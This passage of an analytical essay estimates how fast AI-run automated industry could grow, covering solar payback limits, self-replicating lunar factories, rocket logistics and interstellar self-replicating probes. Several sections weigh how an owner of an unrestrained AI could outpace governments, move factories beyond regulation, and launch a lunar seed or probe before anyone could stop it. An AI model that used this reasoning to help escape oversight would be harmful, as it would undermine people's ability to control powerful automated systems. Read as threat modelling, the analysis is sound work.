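So far the economy has used 2017 production methods, which suited human workers earning human wages. Later in the series, Binder lets the methods change but still allows only technology that exists or once existed.

A factory without people needs no offices, parking lots, driver's cabs or payroll department. Leaving these out brings the growth rate to 0.88 a year if AI also shortens construction times. Binder considers this the most certain of the improvements.

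Equipment could also be much less durable. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow about a billionfold over the life of a machine built to last thirty years, so the machine's contribution would be relatively tiny for nearly all of that time. It makes more sense to build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, though how much cheaper they could be is uncertain. For the more ambitious version, Binder had the AI model Claude estimate how far each kind of equipment could be simplified, and no measurements support those estimates.

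Cheap robot labor also makes some old production methods attractive again. For seventy years, manufacturers have saved on wages by buying more machinery. If robot labor costs less than a tenth of a human wage, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment is a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and a lot of equipment. When Binder lets each industry choose among methods from 1947 to 2017 and adds the other improvements, the growth rate reaches 1.7 to 1.8 a year. Binder's overall central range is 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

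These gains require adapting known designs but no new inventions. A competent older AI model might manage much of this work. But the written record of a 1947 steel mill is probably incomplete, and if MacKenzie and Spinardi are right about tacit knowledge, some of the skill of running one has been lost with the people who had it.

### A solar panel that repays its energy in days

Growth much faster than this needs new technology, and Binder looks first at energy. The energy payback time of a power system is how long it must run to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than 1 divided by the payback time, or 10% a day, so it takes at least 0.69 times the payback time, about seven days, to double.

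Binder estimates that an all-solar electricity industry using today's panels would take about 1.6 years to generate as much energy as it took to build, including the energy its suppliers use. At that rate, the economy could double at most once every 13 months, however cheap everything else became.

Making the same materials more efficiently would not save much energy. Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy it takes to turn ore into metal or oil into plastic. The best iron and aluminum plants already use only about twice that minimum, and decades of engineering have hardly changed the ratio. Using less material could save much more. Most of the mass of a modern solar panel is there to help it survive outdoors for decades, and a fast-growing economy does not need panels to last that long.

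Binder's design is for a solar panel that lasts one year. The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square meter. It rolls out over the ground, and steel staples hold it down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimeter thick. Iron-air batteries supply power at night. They store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust.

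If the system sends its power 1,000 kilometers, building it takes 0.90 million joules for each watt it delivers on average. One watt is one joule per second, so the system repays this energy in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. If making each material took only the thermodynamic minimum energy, repayment would take 3.4 days.

The factories that make the panels and cables take energy to build as well. In a slow economy this hardly matters, because each factory produces for decades. In one that doubles every few weeks, most factories are only weeks old and have produced little, so each panel has to carry a larger share of the energy that went into them. With g now measured per day, Binder's estimates give

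1 = 10.4g + 154g².

The second term is the energy for the factories. The solution is g = 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Longer transport delays or different storage and transmission would change the figure, but it stays between about a week and a month across all the designs Binder considers.

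Sixteen days is about 25 times faster than the limit for today's panels, but it applies only to energy, and other industries would have to speed up too. Binder calculates that even if energy were free, an economy with today's other equipment could grow at a rate of only about 1.5 per year, doubling every five or six months. Chips, vehicles and robots have long supply chains and would probably be the hardest to speed up.

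Nobody has built the system either. Manufacturers do not yet produce panels of this type at scale. One of the battery's catalysts has to last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, although a simpler one would work with some loss of efficiency. Known reserves of iodine and cesium would run out after a few doublings of world power, though seawater contains plenty of iodine and a different panel might not need cesium.

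Physics would allow growth this fast, and perhaps faster. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* points out that duckweed doubles in a day or two, so no fundamental limit keeps the payback time of solar collectors as long as a year. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an industrial economy also has to send electricity across a continent.

Binder developed the design with help from Claude Opus 4.7 and used Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate the size of the factories. So a model of early 2026 could already contribute to a plausible design on paper. As with the bomb designed at Livermore, that is little evidence that the model could get the design to work. The hard part would be finding out why a film or a catalyst fails after three months outdoors, and some of those tests take as long as the part has to last.

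### How long everyone else has

An example shows how much the doubling time matters. Suppose an actor owns 1 percent of the world's industry and reinvests everything, while the other 99 percent grows by 3 percent a year. If the actor's industry doubles every d years, it draws level with everyone else combined after t years, where

0.01 × 2^(t/d) = 0.99 × 1.03^t.

With a doubling time of one year, t is 6.9 years. The table's last column starts when the actor has 10 percent, which may be when others begin to worry.

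| Doubling time | From 1 percent to level | From 10 percent to level |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 years | 16 years | 7.7 years |
| 1 year | 6.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 6 months | 3.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 16 days | 3.5 months | 7 weeks |

The times exclude the years of conversion before the actor's industry reaches its full growth rate. The 16-day row also assumes that every other industry could keep pace with solar panel production.

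Even if its AI is no better than people and its technology no better than today's, the actor catches up within a decade or two. Better design mainly shortens the time everyone else has to respond. A government might notice the growth, pass a law and enforce it in three years, but it could hardly do so in seven weeks, especially if it first had to work out what was happening.

The example also assumes that the rest of the world holds back from automating. If everyone automated at the same time and grew at the same rate, the actor would stay at 1 percent. An older unrestrained model therefore gives its owner the largest advantage when others have chosen not to use AI in this way, or have only AI systems that refuse to help.

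Regulation would have to reach that owner too. Binder doubts it would, because an automated economy could start almost anywhere and would make its owners very rich. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another, and even if the United States and China reached an agreement, every other country would still need to be policed.

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks Binder's analyses show that such growth is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, since the input-output tables put a limit on how fast factories can multiply but don't cover whether governments would allow it. An economy that doubles every year would be hard to hide, though, because it needs mines, power plants and a great deal of construction. At that speed, other countries would have several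 years to cut off its chips or stop it by force.

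## Factories on the Moon and asteroids, and the rockets to start them

Governments could see an automated economy growing on Earth and could stop it. On the Moon, its owner would have sunlight, rock and no one nearby, but rockets would have to bring every tool and spare part that the first factory couldn't make. A better factory design reduces how much has to come from Earth, and more rockets can make up for a worse design, so this case lets us compare the value of better design and more rockets fairly directly.

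### A factory that copies itself

In the summer of 1980, a team at the University of Santa Clara in California designed a factory that would build copies of itself out of lunar soil. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes a 100-tonne starting kit, or seed. After landing, five robots pave the ground with slabs of basalt, a volcanic rock, while others dig up soil. A chemical plant separates the soil into useful materials, a workshop casts and cuts these into parts, and robots assemble the parts into new machines. A roof of solar cells powers everything. The unpacked seed covers a disk 120 meters across.

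| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Chemical plant | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Workshop | 0.1–20.4 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Warehouse, vehicles, navigation beacons and fixed assembly robots | 3.1–4.2 |
| Total | 63.1–145.6 |

The seed takes a year to unpack and then makes 100 tonnes of machinery per working year, enough for one copy of itself. If all the machines cooperate on each new unit, their number grows about 2.7-fold a year instead of doubling, because new machines start helping sooner. After ten working years, the factory would produce more than 1.2 million tonnes a year. The team counted two calendar years for every working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the two-week lunar night. Reaching that output would therefore take 20 calendar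 years, or about 29 if each machine works only on its own copy.

Both the mass and the copying time are assumptions. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because NASA could plausibly have landed that much, roughly the cargo of four Apollo missions. It chose one year on similar grounds. In a paper on the same design, Freitas and Zachary (1981) call the figures for its components "only crude estimates." The low estimate for the workshop, 137 kilograms, is also too small to include the 3-tonne electronics plant that appears elsewhere in the design.

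### Starting with worse machines

A later plan, first published in a journal in 2012 by a group at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, needs much less cargo. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with machines that can't copy themselves, then improving them on the Moon. The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth operate by remote control.

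The second generation of machines is worse than the first. Its alloys are so poor that each machine has to be 2.5 times as heavy, and Metzger and colleagues compare this stage to the technology of the 1700s. After that, each generation builds a better one, usually over two years, and needs fewer parts from Earth than the last.

| Generation | What the Moon makes | What Earth still sends |
|---|---|---|
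| 1 | Nothing yet | Complete machines |
| 2 | Crude machine bodies, solar cells | Robots, boxes of electronics |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubber, the simplest electronic components | Robots, boxes of electronics |
| 3 | Circuit boards, robot bodies, 90% of electronics | Chips, cameras, motors, sensors |
| 4 | Machines for making chips, 95% of electronics | Chips |
| 5 | Chips, complete robots, 99% of electronics | The last 1% of electronics |
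| 6 | Everything | Nothing |

In the slower version of the plan, 12 tonnes of cargo lead to a 156-tonne industry with 60 robots after about 20 years. In the faster version, 41 tonnes lead to as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. The slower version needs less cargo because its factories pause between generations. The industry stays at around 100 tonnes until it can make most of its own electronics.

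These results come from a spreadsheet model, and some are sensitive to its assumptions. The model assumes that a 3D printer produces half a kilogram an hour. Commercial printers of the time produced 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at that speed each generation could take ten years. Metzger and colleagues suggest casting parts in molds instead. If the factory had solar power for 40 percent of the lunar month instead of 70 percent, it would end up less than a tenth as large, so the best sites are a few sunnier peaks near the poles.

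The model also leaves out the cost of developing the machines and paying the remote operators. A related paper, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), estimates that a lunar outpost and the industrial hardware would together cost less than 30 percent of the combined civil space budgets of the countries that run the International Space Station. If this is roughly right, a rich country could afford both.

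### Closure in tonnes

A self-replicating system's closure is the share of its parts, by mass, that it can make from local material. If closure is c, building M tonnes of industry requires shipping (1 − c) × M tonnes from Earth.

A limit on shipping also limits growth. If S tonnes arrive each year, the industry can add at most S / (1 − c) tonnes a year, however many factories it already has. Once it reaches that limit, it grows by the same amount every year instead of doubling at regular intervals.

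| Closure | Shipped from Earth to build 1 million tonnes | Growth that 100 tonnes of cargo a year allows |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes a year |
| 96% | 40,000 tonnes | 2,500 tonnes a year |
| 99% | 10,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes a year |
| 99.9% | 1,000 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes a year |
| 99.99% | 100 tonnes | 1 million tonnes a year |

Raising closure from 96 to 99.99 percent helps as much as having 400 times as many rockets.

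It is unclear how high closure could go with known technology. NASA cites studies that found 90 to 96 percent, but those factories made other products and did not have to reproduce their own machinery. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) designed a small spacecraft around current and near-term technology and estimated that it could copy 70 percent of its mass. Its chips and other microelectronics would all come from Earth.

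Metzger's equipment list gives another estimate of closure. Electronics make up about 390 kilograms of the first 7.7 tonnes, or 5 percent, so a factory that made everything else would have a closure of about 95 percent. If it also made 90 percent of its electronics, closure would rise to 99.5 percent. This is why Metzger and colleagues include chip factories on the Moon. In their model, the cargo needed grows exponentially if the lunar factories never make their own chips, even though each chip weighs almost nothing.

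### The last few percent

NASA calls the parts that still come from Earth "vitamin parts." They include chips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make because each one depends on a long chain of other equipment. For example, the balls in a good bearing have to be almost perfectly round, so the factory needs a precise grinding machine, which has bearings of its own, and an even more precise instrument to check the result.

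Such chains can end or go on forever. Suppose a factory starts with n kinds of parts, and making each kind requires on average r new kinds that weren't on the list. Those need further parts in turn, so the full list has

n × (1 + r + r² + ...) = n / (1 − r)

kinds of parts, as long as r is less than 1. At r = 0.5 the list doubles in length. At r = 0.9 it becomes ten times as long, and at r = 1 it never ends. Earth's economy as a whole obviously makes all its own machines, but Freitas and Zachary point out that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be. Ellery (2016), in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, considers closure of nearly 100 percent the most critical issue for the whole idea.

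Some materials are a problem too. The 1980 team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery. For one element, the amount is

R = O / (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the machine, I is its share of the soil and E is the fraction the plant recovers. Lunar soil contains 14.4 parts per million of copper. If a machine is 1 percent copper and the plant recovers 93 percent, each kilogram of machine takes about 750 kilograms of soil. The same share of aluminum, which makes up 6.8 percent of the soil, takes only 0.16 kilograms.

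Substitution helps a great deal with bulk materials. A factory that used the same 84 elements as American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of output. The lunar design uses 18 elements and needs only 45 kilograms. For example, it uses aluminum wire insulated with spun basalt, and many of its parts are cast basalt. Even with all 84 elements, the first 90 percent of the output's mass would take no more than 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram, so nearly all the digging would be for the last 10 percent.

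Some precision parts have simpler substitutes. A shaft can turn in a plain metal sleeve instead of on ball bearings, although the sleeve wears faster and is hard to lubricate in a vacuum. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, suggests replacing solar cells with mirrors that heat a metal surface until it gives off electrons.

Chips are much harder to replace. Early computers used vacuum tubes instead, but ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, weighed about 27 tonnes and did only 5,000 additions a second. Metzger and colleagues expect the first lunar chips to be cruder than Earth's but good enough for lunar machines. That seems reasonable for a motor controller but less plausible for an autonomous robot, which needs 10^15 operations a second on Binder's central assumption. Earth's best chips are made with EUV lithography machines, each of which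 weighs more than the 100-tonne seed.

On the Moon, the owner could avoid this problem by running the AI in an ordinary data center on Earth. A signal takes about 2.5 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so the AI could direct the robots from there, and they would need only simple electronics. Metzger and colleagues planned to use human operators and worried about the cost of a growing workforce. An AI with roughly human-level physical skill would remove most of that cost, and it wouldn't have to be a frontier model.

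The same arrangement wouldn't work in the asteroid belt, where a signal's round trip takes half an hour or more. Factories there would need capable AI on site and the chips to run it. Metzger and colleagues still want to move industry to the asteroids as soon as it is self-sufficient, because the Moon's polar ice is limited and the belt has far more of every resource. In their plan, the lunar factories build six spacecraft that carry 72 tonnes of equipment to the dwarf planet Ceres.

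### Rockets in late 2026

The American company SpaceX launches far more mass than everyone else combined. It has more than 11,000 second-generation Starlink internet satellites in orbit, according to *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (Dinner, 2026). Each weighs a little over half a tonne, and the first went up in early 2023, so SpaceX has been launching roughly 1,500 tonnes a year for Starlink alone. The satellites flew on its Falcon 9 rocket, which carries about 17 tonnes of them per launch. At an advertised price of around $70 million per launch, that comes to about $4,000 a kilogram, compared with the $10,000 that Metzger and colleagues considered typical.

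SpaceX's much larger rocket, Starship, is still in testing. Its first 13 flights were all suborbital (Spaceflight Now, *SpaceX to launch first Starlink V3 satellites to orbit on Starship*, 2026). It first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, and released 26 new Starlink satellites. One engine on each stage shut down early, and SpaceX cut the mission short (Boyle, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*, 2026).

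The next flight, on November 13, put another 26 satellites into orbit. The booster came down in the sea. The following day, the launch tower caught the returning upper stage for the first time (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*, 2026). If each satellite weighs about two tonnes, Starship has so far carried around 50 tonnes per flight. SpaceX plans to carry up to 60 satellites at a time, which would weigh more than 100 tonnes.

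Starship can't land heavy cargo on the Moon without refueling in orbit. SpaceX has moved several tonnes of oxygen between tanks inside a single ship, but it hasn't yet tried to transfer fuel from one ship to another. Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) explains that refueling would mean docking two giant spacecraft and transferring hundreds of tonnes of supercold methane and oxygen, possibly over several flights.

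Plans for industry in space are far ahead of the hardware, and nobody has yet run a factory on the Moon. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centers. In February its chief executive, Elon Musk, proposed building such satellites in factories on the Moon. Google has announced two experimental computing satellites for early 2027. The rocket company Blue Origin has made solar cells from simulated lunar soil, but in a laboratory on Earth.

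### How many launches a seed needs

The rocket equation gives the propellant for a trip from Earth orbit to the lunar surface:

propellant = landed mass × (e^(Δv / v) − 1).

Here Δv is the total change in speed, about 5.9 kilometers a second, and v is the speed of the engine's exhaust, about 3.7 kilometers a second for Starship, so the factor in parentheses is about 3.9. Assuming the empty ship weighs 120 tonnes, it needs about 860 tonnes of propellant to carry the 100-tonne seed.

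If each Starship flight can bring 100 tonnes to orbit, sending the seed would take ten launches, one for the seed and nine for tankers. With the 50 tonnes carried so far, the seed would have to be split between two ships, and each would need 14 tankers, for a total of 30 launches. The last two flights were about seven weeks apart. At that rate, ten launches would take 15 months and thirty almost four years. Some propellant would also boil off while the ships waited, so the true numbers are probably a little higher.

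Smaller landers would be more efficient because they wouldn't have to bring a 120-tonne ship down to the surface. Metzger and colleagues use a ratio of four tonnes in Earth orbit for every tonne landed near the lunar poles. The seed would then require 400 tonnes in Earth orbit, about a quarter of what SpaceX launches for Starlink each year. Launching that much at Falcon 9 prices would cost about $1.6 billion, roughly a twentieth of the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money, not counting the cost of developing the landers.

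A government or company with its own large rockets could therefore get a seed to the Moon, so launch capacity isn't what limits it. An actor without rockets would have to buy dozens of launches from the few companies and governments that can provide them, and these providers would probably ask what the cargo was for.

### What has to be invented, and what has to be tried

Even someone who had the rockets today would have no seed factory to launch. According to Borgue and Hein, the only existing self-replicating hardware consists of simple units that assemble themselves or build copies from ready-made parts. Nobody has demonstrated a machine system that can make even most of itself from soil.

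The largest missing invention is a small chip plant that runs on lunar materials. Another is a chemical plant that loses almost none of its chemicals. The 1980 design dissolves lunar soil in hydrofluoric acid, but a tonne of that soil holds only about 174 grams of the fluorine needed to make the acid. A plant that lost more than that per tonne processed would depend on deliveries from Earth. Somebody also has to draw up a complete parts list and check that the factory's own machines can make everything on it. Adding a machine to fill one gap often creates others, because the new machine needs parts too.

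Better AI would probably help most with these problems, because they involve searching a huge number of combinations and computers can do much of that search. Engineers can also do much of the physical work on Earth. The 1980 team thought engineers could start on a simple laboratory demonstration immediately. In 2008 and 2010, Metzger's group and its partners tested machines for extracting oxygen from soil on a Hawaiian volcano.

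Other problems take time to solve, however good the designer is. Lunar dust is sharp and gets into joints, and the surface goes through extreme heat and cold every month. A part that has to survive 100 of these cycles takes eight years to test on the Moon. A vacuum chamber on Earth can cycle through the temperatures faster, but it can't reproduce the Moon's weak gravity, which affects how dust settles and how powders flow through a machine.

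Copying also takes time to test. If each copy is slightly less precise than the one before, the fault may not show until the third or fourth generation, which would take six to eight years at two years per generation. A better designer might predict the fault, and an owner with many rockets could test several designs at once, but both would still have to build quite a few generations before they could be sure that the hundredth would work.

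Design capability is therefore the main constraint on a self-sufficient lunar industry, at least for an actor that already has rockets. An older unrestrained model with good physical skills might be able to operate the factory, and it might adapt a seed that someone else had shown to work, but it is much less likely to be able to invent one. Its owner could partly compensate by shipping more parts, but at 96 percent closure, a million tonnes of industry would take 400 landings of 100 tonnes each, or about 4,000 Starship launches with refueling.

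Those launches would also give other people a way to stop the project. At 96 percent closure, a government could halt the factory's growth at any time by refusing to sell it chips or by closing the launch sites. At 99.99 percent, the 100 tonnes of parts needed for the first million tonnes of industry would fit on one ship, and the owner could send them all before anyone objected.

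## Self-replicating probes sent to other stars

A factory that needed nothing from Earth could work at another star just as it could on the Moon. Its owner would have to add an engine, a way to brake on arrival and an AI that could choose a site and run everything without help. Each new factory could then launch more probes. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) cites Michael Hart's 1975 estimate that a civilization whose probes moved at a tenth of the speed of light could spread them through the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years.

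The energy needed to launch a probe depends mostly on its speed and on the mass of its replicator, the part that makes copies. Proposed replicators range from 30 grams to 500 tonnes.

### Three replicators

*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes the largest probe design. The craft is an enlarged version of Daedalus, a British design for an uncrewed fusion-powered ship that would fly past Barnard's Star. Freitas's version needs far more fuel because it would stop at its destination. It would weigh 10.7 million tonnes at launch, about 94 percent of it fuel.

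The probe reaches 12 percent of the speed of light, coasts for 43 years and brakes into orbit around a moon of a giant planet. It lands a 443-tonne seed, some repair robots and a power supply, about 500 tonnes in all. Over 500 years the seed grows into a factory of 346,000 tonnes. The factory then spends another 500 years building one new probe and collecting fuel for it from the planet's atmosphere, so a generation takes about 1,000 years plus the journey.

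Freitas's assumptions about growth are very cautious. The seed grows 781-fold in 500 years, doubling every 52 years, while the lunar factory from the same year takes one year to copy itself. Building the large factory first still saves much time, because the seed alone would take 390,000 years to make a probe. If the factory kept growing for another 500 years before making probes, it could finish three every two years.

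Freitas presents the design to show that the idea is plausible, not as a blueprint. He based the masses on 1970s industrial equipment, in some cases assuming a tenfold improvement. For three kinds of robot, the formula gave a mass too small to be credible, so he simply raised it to one tonne.

Borgue and Hein designed a small probe that weighs about 70 kilograms. It can't copy 23 of those kilograms, which include its radio, sensors, solar cells and chips. Asteroids contain the raw materials for these parts, but the machines that print electronics weigh more than 100 kilograms each, and the probe would have to copy those machines too. That would take a large factory, and Borgue and Hein judged in 2020 that no existing AI could run one. Their probe therefore carries a stock of finished electronics and stops copying itself when the stock runs out. It also has to stay in the solar system, because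 it runs on sunlight and asteroids contain too little uranium for it to use nuclear power instead.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, assume a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They base this figure on biology rather than on a design. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and an acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making acorns. Instructions would add little mass, since DNA can store nearly 10^21 bits per gram. An asteroid is a harder place to start than soil, so they allow 30 grams rather than one, and keep Freitas's figure of 500 tonnes as an upper limit.

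The acorn is fairly weak evidence because it grows from air, water and a few dissolved minerals, and doesn't have to refine metal, build a radio or launch anything. Armstrong and Sandberg ask only what known physics allows and what people might plausibly build over the next few millennia, a much looser standard than Borgue and Hein's. Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit is also uncertain, because nobody has drawn up a complete parts list for Freitas's seed or the lunar one.

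### Whether a large replicator is close

Ellery, a space roboticist at Carleton University in Canada, is much more optimistic, and in 2025 described large self-replicating probes as "within immediate human capacities." The fuller argument, in Ellery's *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), is that every machine in a factory, from excavators to 3D printers, is an arrangement of electric motors controlled by electronics. A system that could print motors and electronics from local rock could therefore build all of these machines, including a copy of itself.

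Ellery's group has made some of the pieces. It has printed most of an electric motor, although the coils were wound wire and people did part of the assembly by hand. It has also melted aluminum alloy with a lens and laid it on silicone plastic, a step toward printing wires and insulation together. Planetary Perspectives' *Cosmic Clue* reports that the group has extracted aluminum from simulated lunar soil and printed working hardware from it. As of 2022, the group had not printed the vacuum tubes that Ellery wants to use instead of chips.

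A printed motor is still a long way from a machine that can print motors, and the hardest parts to make are probably the same precision components that stand in the way of a lunar factory. Ellery also thinks a self-replicating probe needs a highly capable AI, and doubts that language models are suitable because they don't learn by sensing and moving in the physical world. Such an AI would presumably need a lot of computing, which is hard to provide with bulky vacuum tubes. Ellery proposes wiring the tubes directly into neural networks, but nobody has shown that such a network could run a mine.

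Another objection is that copying errors would build up until the probes stopped working. Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, discusses recent claims that such machines must fail after a certain number of generations. There are good remedies for errors in the instructions, at least. Freitas's seed carries six copies of the instructions, and robots bury three of them on the far side of the moon. The computers read two copies at a time and check a third if they differ. Ellery proposes error-correcting codes, along with precise measurement to keep the parts accurate.

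A project would not need many generations anyway. Ellery calculates that 24 generations would fill the galaxy if each probe made two copies. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs only two or three, because the replicators build a large industry at the first stop and launch probes from there to every distant target at once.

Ellery also suggests limiting how many generations a probe can produce, so that its descendants can't multiply out of control. Builders who wanted a permanent result would leave out both that limit and a command to turn back.

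### The cost of braking

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a fixed launcher, such as a magnetic gun or a laser, gives the probe its speed. The probe then carries only the fuel it needs to stop. Its mass at launch is

launch mass = replicator mass × e^(artanh(v/c) × c/u),

where v is the speed of the probe, u is the speed of the exhaust and c is the speed of light. At low speeds artanh(v/c) is almost equal to v/c, and the formula turns into the ordinary rocket equation.

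The exhaust speed depends on η, the share of the fuel's mass that the engine turns into energy:

u/c = √(2η − η²).

For nuclear fission, η is about 0.0008, so the exhaust leaves at 4 percent of the speed of light, roughly 3,200 times as fast as Starship's. To stop from half the speed of light, the probe must then be about a million times as heavy as the replicator. A 30-gram replicator needs a 31-tonne probe, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 35 tonnes.

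They name engine efficiency as one of the two weakest parts of the plan, and nobody has flown a rocket anything like the one they describe. They assume the engine extracts 90 percent of the energy in its fuel. At 50 percent, the same formula gives 3,400 tonnes instead of 31. They also assume the rocket gradually uses up its own structure as exhaust, leaving only the 30 grams. If a single kilogram of engine remained as well, the probe would have to be 34 times as heavy.

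The other weak part is dust. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit the probe with the energy of a grenade. To expect one arrival, the owner has to launch

R = e^(dAρ)

probes, where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous specks per unit of volume. For the most distant reachable galaxies and a cross-section of 1 square centimeter, R comes to 31, and Armstrong and Sandberg allow 40. Slower probes need only two per galaxy. Because the density of dust is in the exponent, ten times as much dust would raise the 31 to about 700 trillion.

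The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg suppose the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power and the launcher loses half of that. The table shows how long the swarm would need to launch probes to every galaxy within reach.

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass with 30 g replicator | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 g replicators | Launch time, 500-tonne replicators |
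|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The probes in the last row rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which works only for very distant galaxies.

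Launching to a single star takes far less energy. On the same assumptions, the swarm could launch one 500-tonne replicator at half the speed of light in about two minutes. Anyone who already had a swarm would therefore have little reason to spend years shrinking the replicator.

### Energy for a single probe

An actor without a swarm would have a very good reason. Take one fission probe that carries 30 grams at half the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is

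(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1) × mc² = 0.155 × 35,000 kg × c² = 4.87 × 10^20 joules.

Ellery puts the power use of present-day civilization at 20 trillion watts, or 6.3 × 10^20 joules a year. The probe's kinetic energy equals about nine months of world energy use, and a launcher that wasted half its energy would use a year and a half's worth. A 500-tonne replicator needs a probe of 580 million tonnes, whose kinetic energy equals about 13 million years of world energy use.

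Shrinking the replicator from 500 tonnes to 30 grams thus cuts the energy needed by a factor of about 17 million. An economy would have to double 24 times to make up for that, which would take 24 years if it doubled every year. The last doublings would have to happen in space, because the economy would by then use far more power than Earth receives from the sun.

Better brakes could save almost as much energy as a smaller replicator. A magnetic sail, for example, would slow the probe without fuel by pushing against the galaxy's magnetic field. If the sail weighed little, a 500-tonne replicator at half the speed of light would take about 11 years of world energy use instead of 13 million years. Armstrong and Sandberg leave magnetic sails out to keep their assumptions cautious.

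The owner can also accept a longer journey. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, is about 4.3 light-years away, according to Explaining Science's *Breakthrough Starshot* (2026). The next table covers a 500-tonne replicator sent there with Armstrong and Sandberg's fission rocket, ignoring losses in the launcher.

| Speed | Travel time (years) | Mass at launch (tonnes) | Kinetic energy, as world energy use |
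|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/s | 43,000 | 501 | 11 seconds |
| 1% of light speed | 430 | 640 | 40 hours |
| 10% of light speed | 43 | 6,300 | 4.5 years |
| 20% of light speed | 21.5 | 83,000 | 240 years |
| 50% of light speed | 8.6 | 580 million | 13 million years |

Most of the 13 million years comes from requiring half the speed of light. An economy a hundred times the size of today's, or seven doublings away, could supply the energy for the 10 percent row in about a month, even if the launcher wasted half of it. No one can do this today, but it requires much less than a Dyson swarm.

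A fast launch requires more than energy. If a magnetic gun accelerated the probe at 10,000 times Earth's gravity, about the acceleration of an artillery shell, it would need a barrel 140 million kilometers long to reach half the speed of light. That is nearly the distance from Earth to the Sun. For the 35-tonne probe, the gun would have to deliver those nine months of world energy in half an hour. A laser needs no barrel, but it has to stay focused on the probe over a similar distance. Even a tiny replicator would need an enormous launcher to travel that fast, unless better brakes made the rest of the probe tiny too.

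### What happened to Breakthrough Starshot

The best-known attempt to build a fast, light interstellar craft has stalled. In 2016 the billionaire Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to use powerful lasers to push tiny probes to 20 percent of the speed of light. *Voyage to Nowhere* (Scoles, 2025), an article in Scientific American, reports that the plan has quietly disappeared. The online version, *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, quotes an e-mail from Starshot's executive director, Pete Worden, who wrote that the program was "on hold" and that he and his colleagues were trying to pass parts of it to others.

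Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success Part I* (2026) disputes that the project failed. According to the essay, the organizers paused it in 2024 to restructure it and look for broader support, and the first phase had met its goal of looking for problems that could stop the project and seeing whether credible solutions existed. Researchers have continued to publish papers since the pause, according to Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026). But even according to this defense of the project, the laser and the sail still need extensive work.

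Starshot's main obstacle was probably delivering the energy rather than producing it. A 1-gram craft at that speed carries about 0.5 gigawatt-hours, which a large power station produces in half an hour, but that energy has to reach an extremely light sail within minutes without burning it up. Starshot also had a much easier task than a self-replicating probe, since its craft would have flown past the star without braking or building anything there. The pause may reflect a shortage of money more than any flaw in the physics, but it is still a reason to doubt that a 30-gram replicator is the easy option just because it needs less energy.

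### Whether a slow launch is irreversible

A slow probe avoids nearly all of these problems. At 30 kilometers a second, less than twice the speed of Voyager 1, a 500-tonne replicator has a kinetic energy of about 60 gigawatt-hours. The Three Gorges Dam generates that much in under three hours. Real rockets waste a lot of energy, but the dam could generate even a hundred times as much in 12 days. Energy would not be a serious constraint for an actor that already had a working replicator and large rockets.

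The probe would take about 43,000 years to reach Proxima Centauri, though, and for nearly all of that time other people could try to stop it. An interceptor only twice as fast, launched a century later, would catch the probe after another century. A craft travelling at 10 percent of the speed of light could leave almost 43,000 years later and still arrive first. If humanity spent MacAskill's 10,000 years on reflection, the probe would have covered less than a quarter of the distance by the end.

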